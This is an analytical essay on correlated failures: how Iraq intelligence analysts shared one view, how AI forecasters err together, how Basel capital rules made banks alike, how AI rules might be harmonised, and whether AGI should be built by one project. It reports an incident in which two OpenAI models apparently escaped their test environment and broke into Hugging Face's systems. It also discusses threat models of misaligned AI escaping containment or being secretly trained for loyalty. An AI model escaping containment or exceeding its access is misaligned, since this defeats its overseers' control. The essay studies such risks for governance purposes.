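After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics blamed the agencies for not sharing what they knew. The WMD Commission found a different problem in the case of Iraq: "most analysts were thinking the same thing". Congress had already passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004, which requires mechanisms for alternative analysis, such as "red teams" that argue against the prevailing view. The commission wanted these groups to be free to cause trouble and to argue that a threat was smaller than people thought as well as larger, unlike Team B, a 1970s exercise that only took a harder line.

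A less dramatic reform, which may matter more, now requires the agencies that collect information to check the reliability of their sources before an estimate uses them. This should catch an informant whom the agency has already labelled a fabricator, but it might not have caught Curveball, whom the DIA still trusted.

Formal mechanisms for challenging shared assumptions also help only if people use them. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the agencies already had such mechanisms in 2002 but did not use them on Iraq.

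Psychologists have studied whether an assigned critic can replace a real one. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared people playing devil's advocate with people who really disagreed. Varol (2018), summarising such research, writes that groups with an appointed devil's advocate were hardly more original than groups with no dissenter, whereas real dissent led to more and better solutions. This may be because an objection is easy to ignore when the person raising it does not believe it.

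Devil's advocates may still be useful where people already disagree. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) describes an experiment in which groups of three repeatedly divided money between two options. Groups were less inclined to stick with a losing option if their members had started with different preferences and one of them also played devil's advocate. Results from a laboratory game may not apply to decisions about war, but the agencies in 2002 did have real dissenters. Making the CIA answer the Energy Department's evidence point by point might have helped more than appointing a critic inside the CIA.

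### What averaging can do

Another way to keep a dissent from disappearing is to average everyone's forecasts instead of reporting what most people think. The diversity prediction theorem, which is separate from Hong and Page's theorem about problem solvers, shows how much this helps:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared distance between each forecast and the average forecast. Suppose the truth is 50 and two people forecast 40 and 70. Their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. Both forecasts are 15 away from their average of 55, so the spread is 225. Subtracting 225 from 250 leaves 25, the squared error of the average forecast. If the two people had forecast 60 and 70, each would have been just as accurate, but the spread would have been only 25 and the squared error of their average forecast would have been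 225.

The theorem is simple algebra and holds for any set of numbers, so it does not imply that more diversity is always better. Adding a third forecast of 130 to the original two raises the spread from 225 to 1,400, but it also raises the average squared error from 250 to 2,300. The squared error of the average forecast therefore rises from 25 to 900.

The Brier score of a forecast on a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Suppose five of six agencies had put the chance that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme at 80%, and the sixth had put it at 20%. The average would have been 70%. Because Iraq was not rebuilding the programme, the average would have scored 0.49, compared with 0.64 for the majority's forecast, but readers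 would still have concluded that Iraq was probably rebuilding it. A lone dissenter can improve a forecast much more by persuading the others than by being averaged with them.

### How far AI forecasters err together

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) applied this kind of analysis to AI by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models had Brier scores of 0.16 to 0.18 (lower is better), about twice the human crowd's 0.084, and all three tended to overestimate the chance of a "yes".

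The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The formula for effective votes makes the three models together equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation was almost the same without the 27% of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the models act as "a single oracle with noise".

That conclusion is too strong, because errors on yes-or-no questions are correlated even between forecasters who have nothing in common. Forecasts between 0% and 100% all miss in the same direction, too low if the answer is yes and too high if it is no. If half of all answers are yes and two people choose their probabilities completely at random, their errors will have a correlation of 0.75, almost as high as the models'. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but these come from earlier research on different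 questions.

The theorem gives a better idea of how much the models differed. Their average Brier score was 0.175, and the study's figures imply a spread of about 0.026, so averaging the three models' forecasts would give a score of about 0.15. That is slightly better than the best model's 0.161 but still much worse than the crowd's score. An organisation can also measure the spread among its own forecasters before the outcome is known, whereas it can measure their errors only afterwards.

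Spiro tested whether the models' biases had passed into the human crowd by looking at 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models', mostly because both were moving towards the truth. Once Spiro allowed for that, the crowd moved only about 0.2 percentage points towards the models for every 10-point gap between them. The uncertainty range for this estimate ran from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them.

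This is weak evidence that people are resisting AI's influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The later forecast it used was the first recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old and few forecasters can have relied on it. Metaculus also attracts unusually skilled forecasters, and its crowd forecast is a median, so a few people copying AI would hardly change it.

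The influence may instead have run mainly from people to models. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's biases on five subjects, such as health and technology, had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases. Spiro suggests that the models had learned people's biases from their writing. If so, a model asked for a second opinion may repeat a common human mistake. The correlation later fell to −0.28, but with only five subjects, chance could easily explain the change.

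### Bots as accurate as the best human forecasters

AI forecasters have improved since those models. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest. It also ranked 33rd against just the 54 people who took part most, so it probably did well partly because it answered more questions than most people did. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems on ForecastBench, its own test, have probably caught up with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records.

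The value of keeping both the bots and the superforecasters depends on whether they make the same mistakes, which equal accuracy does not show. Suppose each group has a Brier score of 0.10. If they always give the same forecast, averaging their forecasts leaves the score at 0.10. If they differ by 20 percentage points on every question, averaging improves the score to 0.09, and if they differ by 40 points, it improves to 0.06.

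Bots built on the same model can also differ. In Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, which covers an autumn 2025 tournament, the software and instructions around the model made a much larger difference to results once everyone used a leading model. But bots with different scores may still be wrong about the same events.

It is also unclear how much AI forecasters add to what people already know. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for some questions. According to *The copier line*, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. A bot that copies the market price can look very accurate without adding any information. If traders in that market also consult bots, the price and the bots' forecasts may come to depend on each other, and their agreement will then be weak evidence that either is right.

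### When analysts consult the same model

An accurate model can improve every analyst's forecast and still make their combined forecast worse. The table gives a made-up example in Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | Average analyst | Spread | Average of all forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts work alone | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| All consult a fairly good model | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| All consult a very good model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

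The fairly good model helps anyone who relies on a single analyst, but slightly harms an organisation that averages all the analysts' forecasts. The very good model helps both. So as models improve, the accuracy lost when analysts all consult the same one is likely to matter less on ordinary questions.

AI might well have prevented some of the mistakes about Iraq. Using a model with access to every agency's files, the army's analysts could have found the dimensions of Iraq's rocket. The model could also have detected that one of the Niger documents referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", when that date was a Friday. The CIA took months to examine those documents, which the International Atomic Energy Agency recognised at once as forgeries.

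The same model would also have drawn on almost 100 reports from Curveball and a decade of analyses that assumed Iraq was hiding weapons. It might well have concluded that Iraq had biological weapons, and a second company's model would have used the same files. Analysts in every agency could then have reached the same wrong conclusion and taken one another's agreement as confirmation. The WMD Commission describes a similar problem with the president's daily briefings, in which repeated reports from one source looked like growing evidence.

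Analysts who all consult one model may also lose the disagreements that would warn the people they advise. The dispute over the tubes was a sign that the nuclear evidence was weaker than the estimate suggested. If the Energy Department's analysts had accepted a model's answer instead of doing their own calculations, perhaps nobody in government would have argued that the tubes were for rockets.

As a simple precaution, analysts can write down their own forecasts and reasons before they consult a model. Their managers can then average the two sets of forecasts and look into the largest differences. This takes extra time and still requires specialists who know enough to disagree with the model. Paying for those specialists may be hard to justify once the model is usually right.

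## Common rules for banks and for AI across countries

Countries often coordinate by harmonising their rules, which means making them alike. This stops companies from escaping strict rules by moving, but a mistake in a common rule can mislead companies everywhere. International rules on bank capital may have misled banks in this way before the 2008 financial crisis.

### How common rules made banks alike

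In 1988, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose members now come from 28 jurisdictions, set a minimum for the capital that international banks must have to absorb losses. The minimum depends on a risk weight, a percentage that reflects how risky the committee considers each kind of asset:

capital required = 8% × risk weight × value of the asset

The table adapts an example from Romano's *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (2019). Mortgage-backed securities entitle investors to the repayments on a pool of home loans.

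| $1,000 invested in | Risk weight | Capital required | Loss that would use it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business loans | 100% | $80 | 8% |
| Mortgages | 50% | $40 | 4% |
| Highly rated mortgage-backed securities | 20% | $16 | 1.6% |
| Government bonds | 0% | $0 | Any |

Suppose $1,000 earns the bank $12 a year in business loans, $8 in mortgages and $6 in mortgage-backed securities, after borrowing costs. The securities earn the least in dollars but return the most on the bank's capital, at 37.5%, compared with 20% for mortgages and 15% for business loans.

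The low weight for mortgages was reasonable in the 1980s, when lenders gave them only to people with good credit. By the mid-2000s, lenders were also giving subprime mortgages to people with poor credit, who could repay only if house prices kept rising. Rating agencies gave securities made from these loans the same high grades as before, so banks needed no extra capital to hold them. Like the fault in CrowdStrike's software, the weights did little harm until conditions changed. Romano suggests that regulators may have been slow to reconsider the weights partly because many countries had to agree to any change.

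Romano argues that Basel's common risk weights led banks around the world to buy the same assets. Banks held more mortgage-backed securities than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds, which had no reason under the Basel rules to hold them. Many of the buyers were outside the United States. By January 2007, commercial banks had raised $714 billion through a kind of short-term dollar borrowing typically used to pay for such securities. Non-American banks accounted for $412 billion of it. When prices fell, the banks' similar risk models signalled them to sell at the same time. In Romano's view, a crisis that might have stayed mostly among American banks became global.

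### What else caused the crisis

The comparison with other investors is weaker than it looks, because banks also created these securities and held some only until they could find buyers. But the Basel rules had a similar effect elsewhere. They treated government bonds as risk-free, which encouraged European banks to hold bonds of governments that later struggled to repay.

The economist Gary Gorton, whose account Romano accepts, describes the crisis as a run on banks by institutions instead of ordinary depositors. Banks had borrowed heavily for very short periods, often overnight, with mortgage-backed securities as collateral. When subprime borrowers began to default, lenders could not tell which banks held the bad loans, so they stopped lending to all of them. Much of this borrowing took place outside the regulated banking system. Better risk weights might have left fewer banks exposed to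 the run without preventing it.

Goodhart and Wagner explained that banks also had reasons to imitate one another whatever the rules. Romano accepts this but argues that the Basel risk weights gave banks an obvious asset to converge on. American politicians of both parties wanted more people to own homes, and companies outside the Basel system made many of the mortgages. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of the best-known failures, were not commercial banks.

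The Basel rules were also only a minimum, so any country could have demanded more capital. The United States had an extra rule, a leverage ratio, which requires a minimum amount of capital for every dollar of assets, however safe they seem. Romano cites the economist Ashoka Mody's finding that European banks, which mostly lacked this rule, had borrowed more before the crisis and were in worse condition after it. This is some evidence that the extra American rule helped, although European banks also had fewer profitable investments available and got less decisive help from their governments.

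Overall, the common weights probably helped to spread the crisis, but it is much less clear that different national rules would have contained it.

### Reviewed departures from the common rules

In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, Romano first proposed keeping the Basel rules as the default but letting countries replace parts of them. A country would propose a departure, and other countries' regulators would review it. If they approved it, they would keep monitoring its effect on the global financial system and withdraw permission if it made a crisis more likely.

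In one of Romano's examples, a country would replace risk weights with a leverage ratio and require banks to issue debt that would be repaid only after their other debts if they failed. At a ratio of 5%, $1,000 of any asset would require $50 of capital. With the same earnings as before, business loans would return 24% on capital, mortgages 16% and mortgage-backed securities 12%. Banks in that country would favour business loans while banks elsewhere favoured the securities, so a collapse in house prices would be less likely to ruin both. However, a leverage ratio rewards banks for choosing the assets that earn most, which are often the riskiest.

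A country could also apply both rules to the same bank and require the higher of the two amounts of capital. The returns would then be 12% on the securities, 16% on mortgages and 15% on business loans, so no asset would stand out as much. One rule could make up for mistakes in the other, even if every country used the same two rules. Banks would need more capital, though, which could make loans more expensive.

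The review is the hardest part of Romano's proposal. Regulators would have to decide whether a departure makes a global crisis more likely, but Romano cites a survey that found 31 ways to measure that risk, based on ten definitions. The reviewers would also include the people who wrote the common rules. In 2005, a panel of regulators who believed that mortgage-backed securities were safe might have approved an even lower weight for them.

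Romano hopes regulators could learn which rules work best by comparing countries, or by experimenting within one. In 2004, the American securities regulator suspended a restriction on betting against share prices for a random selection of companies. It found none of the harm managers had predicted and changed the rule. That experiment could produce results quickly because share prices move every day. But global financial crises are decades apart, so a country with a worse rule could look successful for twenty years.

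### The case for common rules

The Basel Committee wanted to make banks safer and to stop them from gaining an advantage through weaker national rules. When rules differ between countries, companies can move their business to wherever the rules are most lenient, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. Suppose a bank pays 10% a year for capital and 2% for deposits. A $1,000 loan costs $26.40 a year to fund if it requires $80 of capital, but $23.20 if it requires $40. The difference, about 0.3% of the loan each year, may be enough for the bank to make its loans through a branch in the country with the lower requirement.

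Governments may then compete to attract business by relaxing their rules. A government that does this gains jobs and tax revenue immediately, while a later crisis also harms other countries. Each government can have a reason to choose weaker rules than they would all choose together, just as each seed company had a reason to use the Texas cytoplasm. A common minimum standard prevents this if countries enforce it.

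Common rules also reduce the cost of compliance, which can help more companies survive. If each of ten countries has its own tests for AI models and each set costs $5 million, a developer pays $50 million to operate in all ten. A giant company could easily afford this, but a start-up with $100 million would spend half its money on tests. Different rules in different countries could therefore reduce the number of developers and the diversity of AI models.

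However, regulators do not need identical rules to work together. Romano points out that countries never fully harmonised their rules on shares and bonds, but their regulators have signed many agreements to share information and help one another with investigations.

### Different rules that give equal protection

AI developers and governments face a similar choice. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) expects that they will have to weigh the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmented rules. Countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules, but Lancieri doubts that harmonisation will go smoothly when so much is at stake.

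Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, an essay for Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, recommends judging another country's rules by "functional equivalence", meaning whether they protect people equally well, not whether they look the same. Turobov's main example is transparency. The Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials who keep the final say over decisions. The Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms, while the G20 asks its members to follow shared principles. According to Turobov, all four approaches let people examine, challenge and correct decisions made with AI.

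That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, which comes from policy documents that show what governments want to achieve but not whether their methods work. For example, a person may learn that an AI system refused them a loan and still have no way to challenge the refusal.

Turobov also argues that these bodies arrived at similar priorities independently, because they face similar problems. But they may have done so partly by reading the same text, since the essay notes that the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, became a baseline that the G20 endorsed and national strategies cite. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence that the priorities are right, like the agreement among foreign intelligence agencies that had all read Curveball's reports. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) lists ten priorities that the four bodies share, including education,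 climate policy and gender equality. None of the ten specifically concerns AI accidents or emergencies, so organisations with very different methods could all neglect them.

### European law and American pledges

The EU and the United States offer a harder test of functional equivalence. The EU has a binding law, the AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

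Other parts of the EU system are weaker or unfinished. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) notes that an amendment to the Act has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into products the EU already regulates.

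The United States relies mostly on voluntary promises at the federal level, while some states regulate particular uses of AI, such as chatbots. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed an accord with the White House. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it came with no means of enforcement. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story from December 2026, the companies have since promised to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027. Because these standards are internal, each company could meet the deadline with a different one. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports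 that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

Companies are still expected to do some of the same things under both systems. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that developers must assign under the code of practice accompanying the Act. Three of these have rough counterparts in the American promises.

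| EU code of practice | Closest American promise |
|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A committee of independent board members reviews compliance |
| Risk ownership | No clear counterpart |
| Risk support and monitoring | An internal team monitors model safety |
| Risk assurance | An outside auditor monitors model safety |

The two governments want similar checks, but the checks may not be equally good. An auditor whom a company hires and can replace may be less willing to report bad news than an official who can demand documents. But an auditor with a large staff might find problems that the EU's small unit misses.

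Outsiders also lack the information to compare the two systems. An executive order in June 2026 encouraged American developers to give the government 30 days of access to advanced models before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish its framework for these reviews. Without that framework, European regulators can't judge whether an American review is as good as their own.

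Functional equivalence also does not rule out common-mode failure. European and American checks could give equal protection and still miss the same dangerous models, especially if both relied on the same few auditing firms or the same tests.

### The weakest regime or a shared blind spot

Whether different national checks make the world safer depends on whether a developer must pass all of them or can choose one. Suppose three countries each test new models, and each misses 10% of the dangerous ones.

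| Arrangement | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|
| All three countries use the same test | 10% |
| Different tests, and a model must pass all three | 0.1% |
| Different tests, and a model needs to pass only one | 27.1% |

The figures for different tests assume independent errors, so the real benefit of having to pass all three would be smaller. But the table shows why supporters and critics of harmonisation can both be right. Critics fear that every country will share one blind spot, as in the first row, while supporters fear that developers will look for the most lenient country, as in the last row.

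A developer cannot avoid the AI Act by moving its headquarters, because the Act also covers foreign companies that offer AI systems in the EU. A company that wants European customers must therefore follow both European and American rules. But it can still release a model elsewhere first, and a model available only in America could help someone attack a European hospital. Some dangers arise before release. In July 2026, according to Gao, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. For harms like these, the world is closer to the last row.

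One company's lax safeguards can also lead another to lower its own, without government involvement. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes a provision that would let Anthropic reduce its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without them.

Polycentric governance, a term associated with the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, is an alternative to both a single world regulator and a free choice of regulators. Several centres of authority overlap, and none is in charge of the others. After the Hugging Face incident, European officials publicly pressed developers to control their models, a group of plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California, and the White House negotiated its accord. If one had failed to act, the others still could have.

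The overlap is essential because, if each authority covered different companies, the problem of the weakest regime would return. But overlap also duplicates work and creates conflicting demands, and each authority may assume that another is dealing with a given problem.

Polycentric governance may be the only realistic option for now. The United States announced in February 2026 that it rejected global governance of AI (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Mengesha considers uniform standards and binding global enforcement unrealistic while governments distrust one another, and suggests starting with national schemes or agreements between pairs of countries.

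### What to share and what to vary

A common minimum standard is most useful where a failure in one country can harm all the others. Containment during testing is a good example, because a model that escapes from a careless laboratory can attack computers anywhere. Governments could agree that developers must test any model capable of hacking before giving it access to outside systems. The American accord already aims to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

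The minimum should specify the result and leave the method open. One laboratory might test models on computers with no internet connection, while another uses a closely monitored network. If the agreement instead required every laboratory to use the same containment software, one flaw in that software could let models escape from all of them. The Basel weights had a similar problem because they specified which assets banks should treat as safe, instead of only how much loss banks had to be able to survive.

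Countries can safely differ more on rules where most of the harm from a bad choice would stay within the country. One country might require a bank to tell customers when AI helped to refuse them a loan, while another requires a bank employee to approve every refusal. If either rule works badly, it mainly affects people in the country that chose it. Banks refuse loans every day, so within a year or two regulators could compare how often each rule leads banks to correct wrong refusals. Comparing defences against financial crises would take much longer.

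Countries should test AI models for dangerous abilities in different ways, even if they share a minimum standard. One government might hire experts to try to get a model to help with a cyberattack, while another examines how the developer trained it. They would then be less likely to miss the same danger, and each could learn from the other's findings if they shared their results.

Countries need to agree on emergency procedures in advance, because there may be no time to negotiate them during an emergency. According to Gao, the European Parliament's lead member on the AI Act complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post. A basic protocol could require developers to notify a named contact in every participating country within a day, using a common severity scale. Mengesha points to similar arrangements for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks.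 The countries would not need to agree on fines, licences or anything else in the AI Act.

Mengesha goes further and proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments file plans for particular emergencies. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. Suppose a developer plans to ask its cloud provider to shut down an escaped model, but the provider plans to wait for a government order. The registry would reveal the mismatch before an emergency, and might also reveal that no official has the power to give the order. Mengesha calls the principle "interoperability over uniformity", meaning that the plans must work together without being the same.

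Organisations might file plans they cannot carry out, as Mengesha acknowledges, or become overconfident just because they have a plan. Regular exercises would expose some of these problems. The registry could also miss emergencies that nobody thought to include, and everyone who relied on it would share that blind spot.

Shared procedures could even cause a common-mode failure if they made everyone react alike. If every hospital switched off the same AI system at the first warning, a false alarm could disrupt care across several countries, much as identical safeguards made Kohli's simulated investors sell together. Countries could reduce this risk by sharing the warning but letting each hospital decide how to respond, based on how well it can manage without the system. Some hospitals would then react too slowly to a real emergency, so the most severe warnings might still have to trigger the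 same action everywhere.

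## One advanced AI project or several

Beyond agreeing on rules for AI developers, governments could merge them. Some plans would combine the West's main efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. One model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. However, Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. A merger would end the competition between these developers and remove any protection that comes from having several of them.

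### Racing, security and power

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, updated in 2025, examines how a merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

Rival developers have a reason to skimp on safety if extra testing would let a competitor overtake them. A merger would remove much of this pressure within the West, but Hadshar and Davidson expect the benefit to be smaller than it first appears, because teams inside a single project can still race one another and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

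The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead, which would give the United States time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But a merged project could be bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its developers to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause, however large its lead.

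The main security worry is theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it would be a more tempting target, and if it were big enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to steal the weights and would have even more reason to after a merger.

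Some people oppose merging Western AI projects mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western rival with the expertise and incentive to expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, making the government a less independent check on it. All this would make a coup easier, particularly if someone secretly trained the AI to be loyal to them.

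A merged project could have limits, such as a ban on political lobbying or a rule letting many companies adapt and sell its models. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that looks robust enough. A powerful project could ignore such rules, whereas a company with rivals has to keep selling good products to survive.

Their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, but they call the question very unclear. They could be wrong if only a single project can be made secure, if regulation fails to restrain separate companies, or if China would not speed up much in response. They also put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10%. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher has more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for less racing.

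Supporters of a merger sometimes say that it will happen anyway, because training AGI will be so expensive. Hadshar and Davidson reply that high costs lead to fewer projects but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

### When one failure is enough

Whether extra projects make the world safer depends on how many of them have to fail to cause a disaster. Suppose each project has an independent 5% chance of failing. With one project, the probability of disaster is 5%. With five, it is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3 million, if all of them have to fail, but 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, if a single failure is enough.

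The table shows what happens when the five projects have weaknesses in common.

| Five projects, each with a 5% risk | All five fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.00003% | 23% |
| Two-fifths of each project's risk is common to all | 2% | 16% |
| Identical | 5% | 5% |

Diversity makes things worse in the right-hand column. Planting several varieties of corn spreads losses over more years, which helps because no single loss is total. If one failed AI project could ruin everything, spreading failures out would create more chances of ruin. To be as safe as one project with a 5% risk, five independent projects would each need a risk of about 1%.

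Different threats belong in different columns.

| Threat | What has to go wrong | Effect of more projects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody finds a reliable way to make AGI safe | Every project's attempt fails | Helpful |
| A small group uses AI to seize power | No other project can expose or resist it | Probably helpful |
| Thieves steal a model that can help make biological weapons | One project's security fails | Harmful |
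| A developer releases such a model | One developer misjudges the danger | Harmful |
| A misaligned AI escapes | Depends on whether other AI systems can contain it | Disputed |

The case for diversity applies only partly to seizures of power, since each extra project is also another group that might attempt one. The most important dispute is whether trustworthy AI systems could restrain a misaligned one that escaped. If they could, several projects are safer than one, but if the escaped system could overpower everyone, each new project adds to the danger.

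A Western merger would still leave more than one project in the world. Suppose there are five Western projects and one Chinese project, each with an independent 5% risk of failure. The chance that at least one fails is 26%, and merging the Western five would reduce it to 10%. But if the merger intensified the race with China and raised each remaining project's risk above about 14%, disaster would become more likely than before. AI Impacts' *AGI in a vulnerable world* adds that merging the large projects will not keep the number of projects small for long if unsafe AGI turns out to be much easier to build than safe AGI and individuals can get enough computing power.

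### The unilateralist's curse

Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 one landowner did, thinking a few would do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to explain why groups of well-meaning people tend to act too often when any one of them can act alone. Each person estimates how good an action would be for everyone. Some estimates are too high, and the most optimistic person acts whatever the others think.

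If each of N people has an independent probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one,

P(someone acts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose an action has a true value of −1, and people's estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. With five people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58%. The formula is the same as for the five AI projects, but the failure here is a mistaken decision, such as releasing a dangerous model, rather than a technical accident. The harm can therefore be avoided without reducing the number of people or projects.

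Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position lower their chance of acting alone. If the five people in the example held a majority vote and obeyed it, they would take the harmful action only 3% of the time. People who cannot communicate can ask themselves what they would conclude if everyone else had decided against acting. In one version of the model, four people who reason this way should each act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Bostrom and colleagues sum up one approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". This approach would let AI developers keep their different methods and opinions but make the most dangerous decisions together.

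The main objection is that many people have done good by defying the majority, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history overall, but suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats the concession as a serious problem for their case. The objection is weaker when an action is hard to undo. The scientists who kept pursuing the bacterial theory of ulcers could have dropped it if it had proved wrong, but a developer who publishes a dangerous model's weights cannot take them back.

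*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people can learn from seeing others hold back. That may help less among AI companies, because a company whose rivals have not released a certain kind of model may conclude that they couldn't build it rather than that they thought it too dangerous.

The same problem occurs in reverse when any one member of a group can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of five countries can veto a resolution that the others support. An international AI project that needed every member's consent could therefore do too little.

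### The case for a single project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a detailed plan for a single project and tentatively favours it. With no close competitor, the developer could slow down when its AI became dangerous, and even a pause of a few months might be hugely valuable. It could also avoid the most dangerous uses of AI without worrying that a rival would benefit from them. Both advantages would be greatest if a single failure were enough to cause disaster.

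The United States, eight allies and any other countries that joined would ban advanced AI training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. The project would train models several times larger than anyone otherwise would, to get well ahead of any competitor. The plan would bring AGI sooner in exchange for more control over when to stop.

The plan's verdict is more favourable than Hadshar and Davidson's, although it too treats concentration of power as one of the main dangers. To reduce that danger, it would divide control among governments. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding countries. Each founding country would hold part of the encrypted weights, and its leaders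 would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Another reason to involve several democracies, given in Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, is that the first project to build AGI might in effect become a world government.

These protections depend on the allies' willingness to use them against the United States, which would have half the data centres on its territory. The kill switches could also create a problem like the Security Council veto. If any founding country could use one alone, and each had a 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake, at least one of the nine would wrongly shut down the project in about 17% of years.

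A single project could include several designs. The coalition could hire several companies to build different systems and decide jointly which to release. It would then have several attempts at making AGI safe, but no company could release a dangerous model on its own. This would not solve the problem of concentrated power, since the same governments would control every system.

Hadshar and Davidson mention the opposite arrangement, in which a central project trains and tests one basic model and many companies adapt and sell it. That would spread power more widely, but flaws in the shared model could turn up in every company's product, just as the many corn hybrids of 1970 shared one vulnerable cytoplasm.

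### Shared ownership instead of a merger

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in one or more AGI companies instead of creating a state project. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom argues that this is more practical than a new international body because company law and property rights already exist. Countries with shares in a foreign project would also have a little less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

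Bostrom adds that a project owned only by Americans would exclude about 96% of the world's population. On the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, such a project would score 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. Worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, which is better but still extremely unequal.

Wide ownership does not guarantee wide control. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote and others, which might go to founders, carry 1,000. Founders who held 1% of the company in 1,000-vote shares would have 91% of the votes if the public held the rest in one-vote shares. Bostrom also suggests protecting foreign investors with remote kill switches that work only if enough countries agree, such as two-thirds of them. This would make a mistaken shutdown much less likely than if each country could act alone.

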